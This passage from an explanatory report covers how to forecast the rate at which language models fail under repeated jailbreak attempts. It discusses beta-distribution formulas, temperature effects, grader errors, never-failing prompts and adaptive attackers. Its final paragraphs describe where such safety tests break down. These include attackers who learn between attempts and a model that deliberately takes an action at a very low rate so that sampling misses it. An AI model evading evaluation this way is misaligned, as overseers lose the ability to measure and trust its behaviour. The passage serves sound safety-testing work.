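The formulas all assume that the tested prompts resemble the ones the model will receive. Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of a particular set of requests, attack method, model and grader, so changing any of these can change the forecast. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and suggest taking the test queries from past use or a small trial release. These queries would probably represent ordinary users well, but would work less well for a new product or a newly discovered way to misuse the model.

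Failure rates also depend on decoding settings such as temperature. The toy model with two tokens implies that, when failure rates are low, the rate at temperature T is roughly the rate at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Biroli found that this rule overstates the effect of temperature. A corrected rule, in which part of the model's resistance doesn't depend on temperature, reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5 at four other temperatures. Until other researchers confirm the corrected rule on larger models, it is safer to test at the temperature people will use.

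Some prompts may never fail, because a filter blocks them every time or because top-p or top-k sampling can remove a token that every harmful response needs. SABER still predicts that they will fail eventually, since a beta distribution gives every prompt a failure rate above zero. In Biroli's experiment, up to 43 of the 400 prompts had no failures in 10,000 attempts when a stricter grader labelled the responses.

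Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never fails, so the any-of-N rate can't rise above 1 − π. Suppose a quarter of the requests in the earlier example never fail and α is still 0.3 for the rest. After 100 attempts, 60% of all requests haven't failed. That includes the 25% that never will, and the other 35% shrinks to about 18% by 1,000 attempts, so the forecast drops from 70% to 57%. A test with 100 attempts can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 0.01%, because a request with the higher rate would still produce no failures 99% of the time. The zero-failure bound for 100 clean responses is much higher, at 3%.

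Grader errors can have the opposite effect by making every prompt appear to fail eventually. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses to every prompt, no prompt can have a measured failure rate below 0.1%. The measured curve will then grow exponentially even if the model never fails. In Biroli's experiment, one grader flagged 4.4% of the responses and another flagged 0.3%. People confirmed 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. Biroli's formula worked with both sets of labels, but a formula can predict what a grader will flag without predicting how much harm the model will do.

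None of these methods applies to an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers, and Biroli and Jones and colleagues also limit their claims to attacks that don't adapt. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on each of the first 100 attempts, then finds a better approach that raises the chance to 1%. A forecast based on the first 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000, but the true chance is over 99.9%. More data from the first 100 attempts wouldn't correct this error. Random sampling could also miss a model that deliberately takes an action at a very low rate, and developers test whether models can do this.

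A tester can check some of these assumptions before relying on a forecast. With 100 responses per prompt, the tester can fit the formula to ten responses per prompt and see whether it predicts the any-of-100 rate. The tester can also fit it to half the prompts and predict the results for the other half. When Biroli did this with the stricter labels, the beta forecasts were off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, and those from the alternative by no more than 1.2. If two formulas pass these checks but their forecasts differ greatly at a million attempts, the tester should report both forecasts, because there is no way to tell from the data which one is right.
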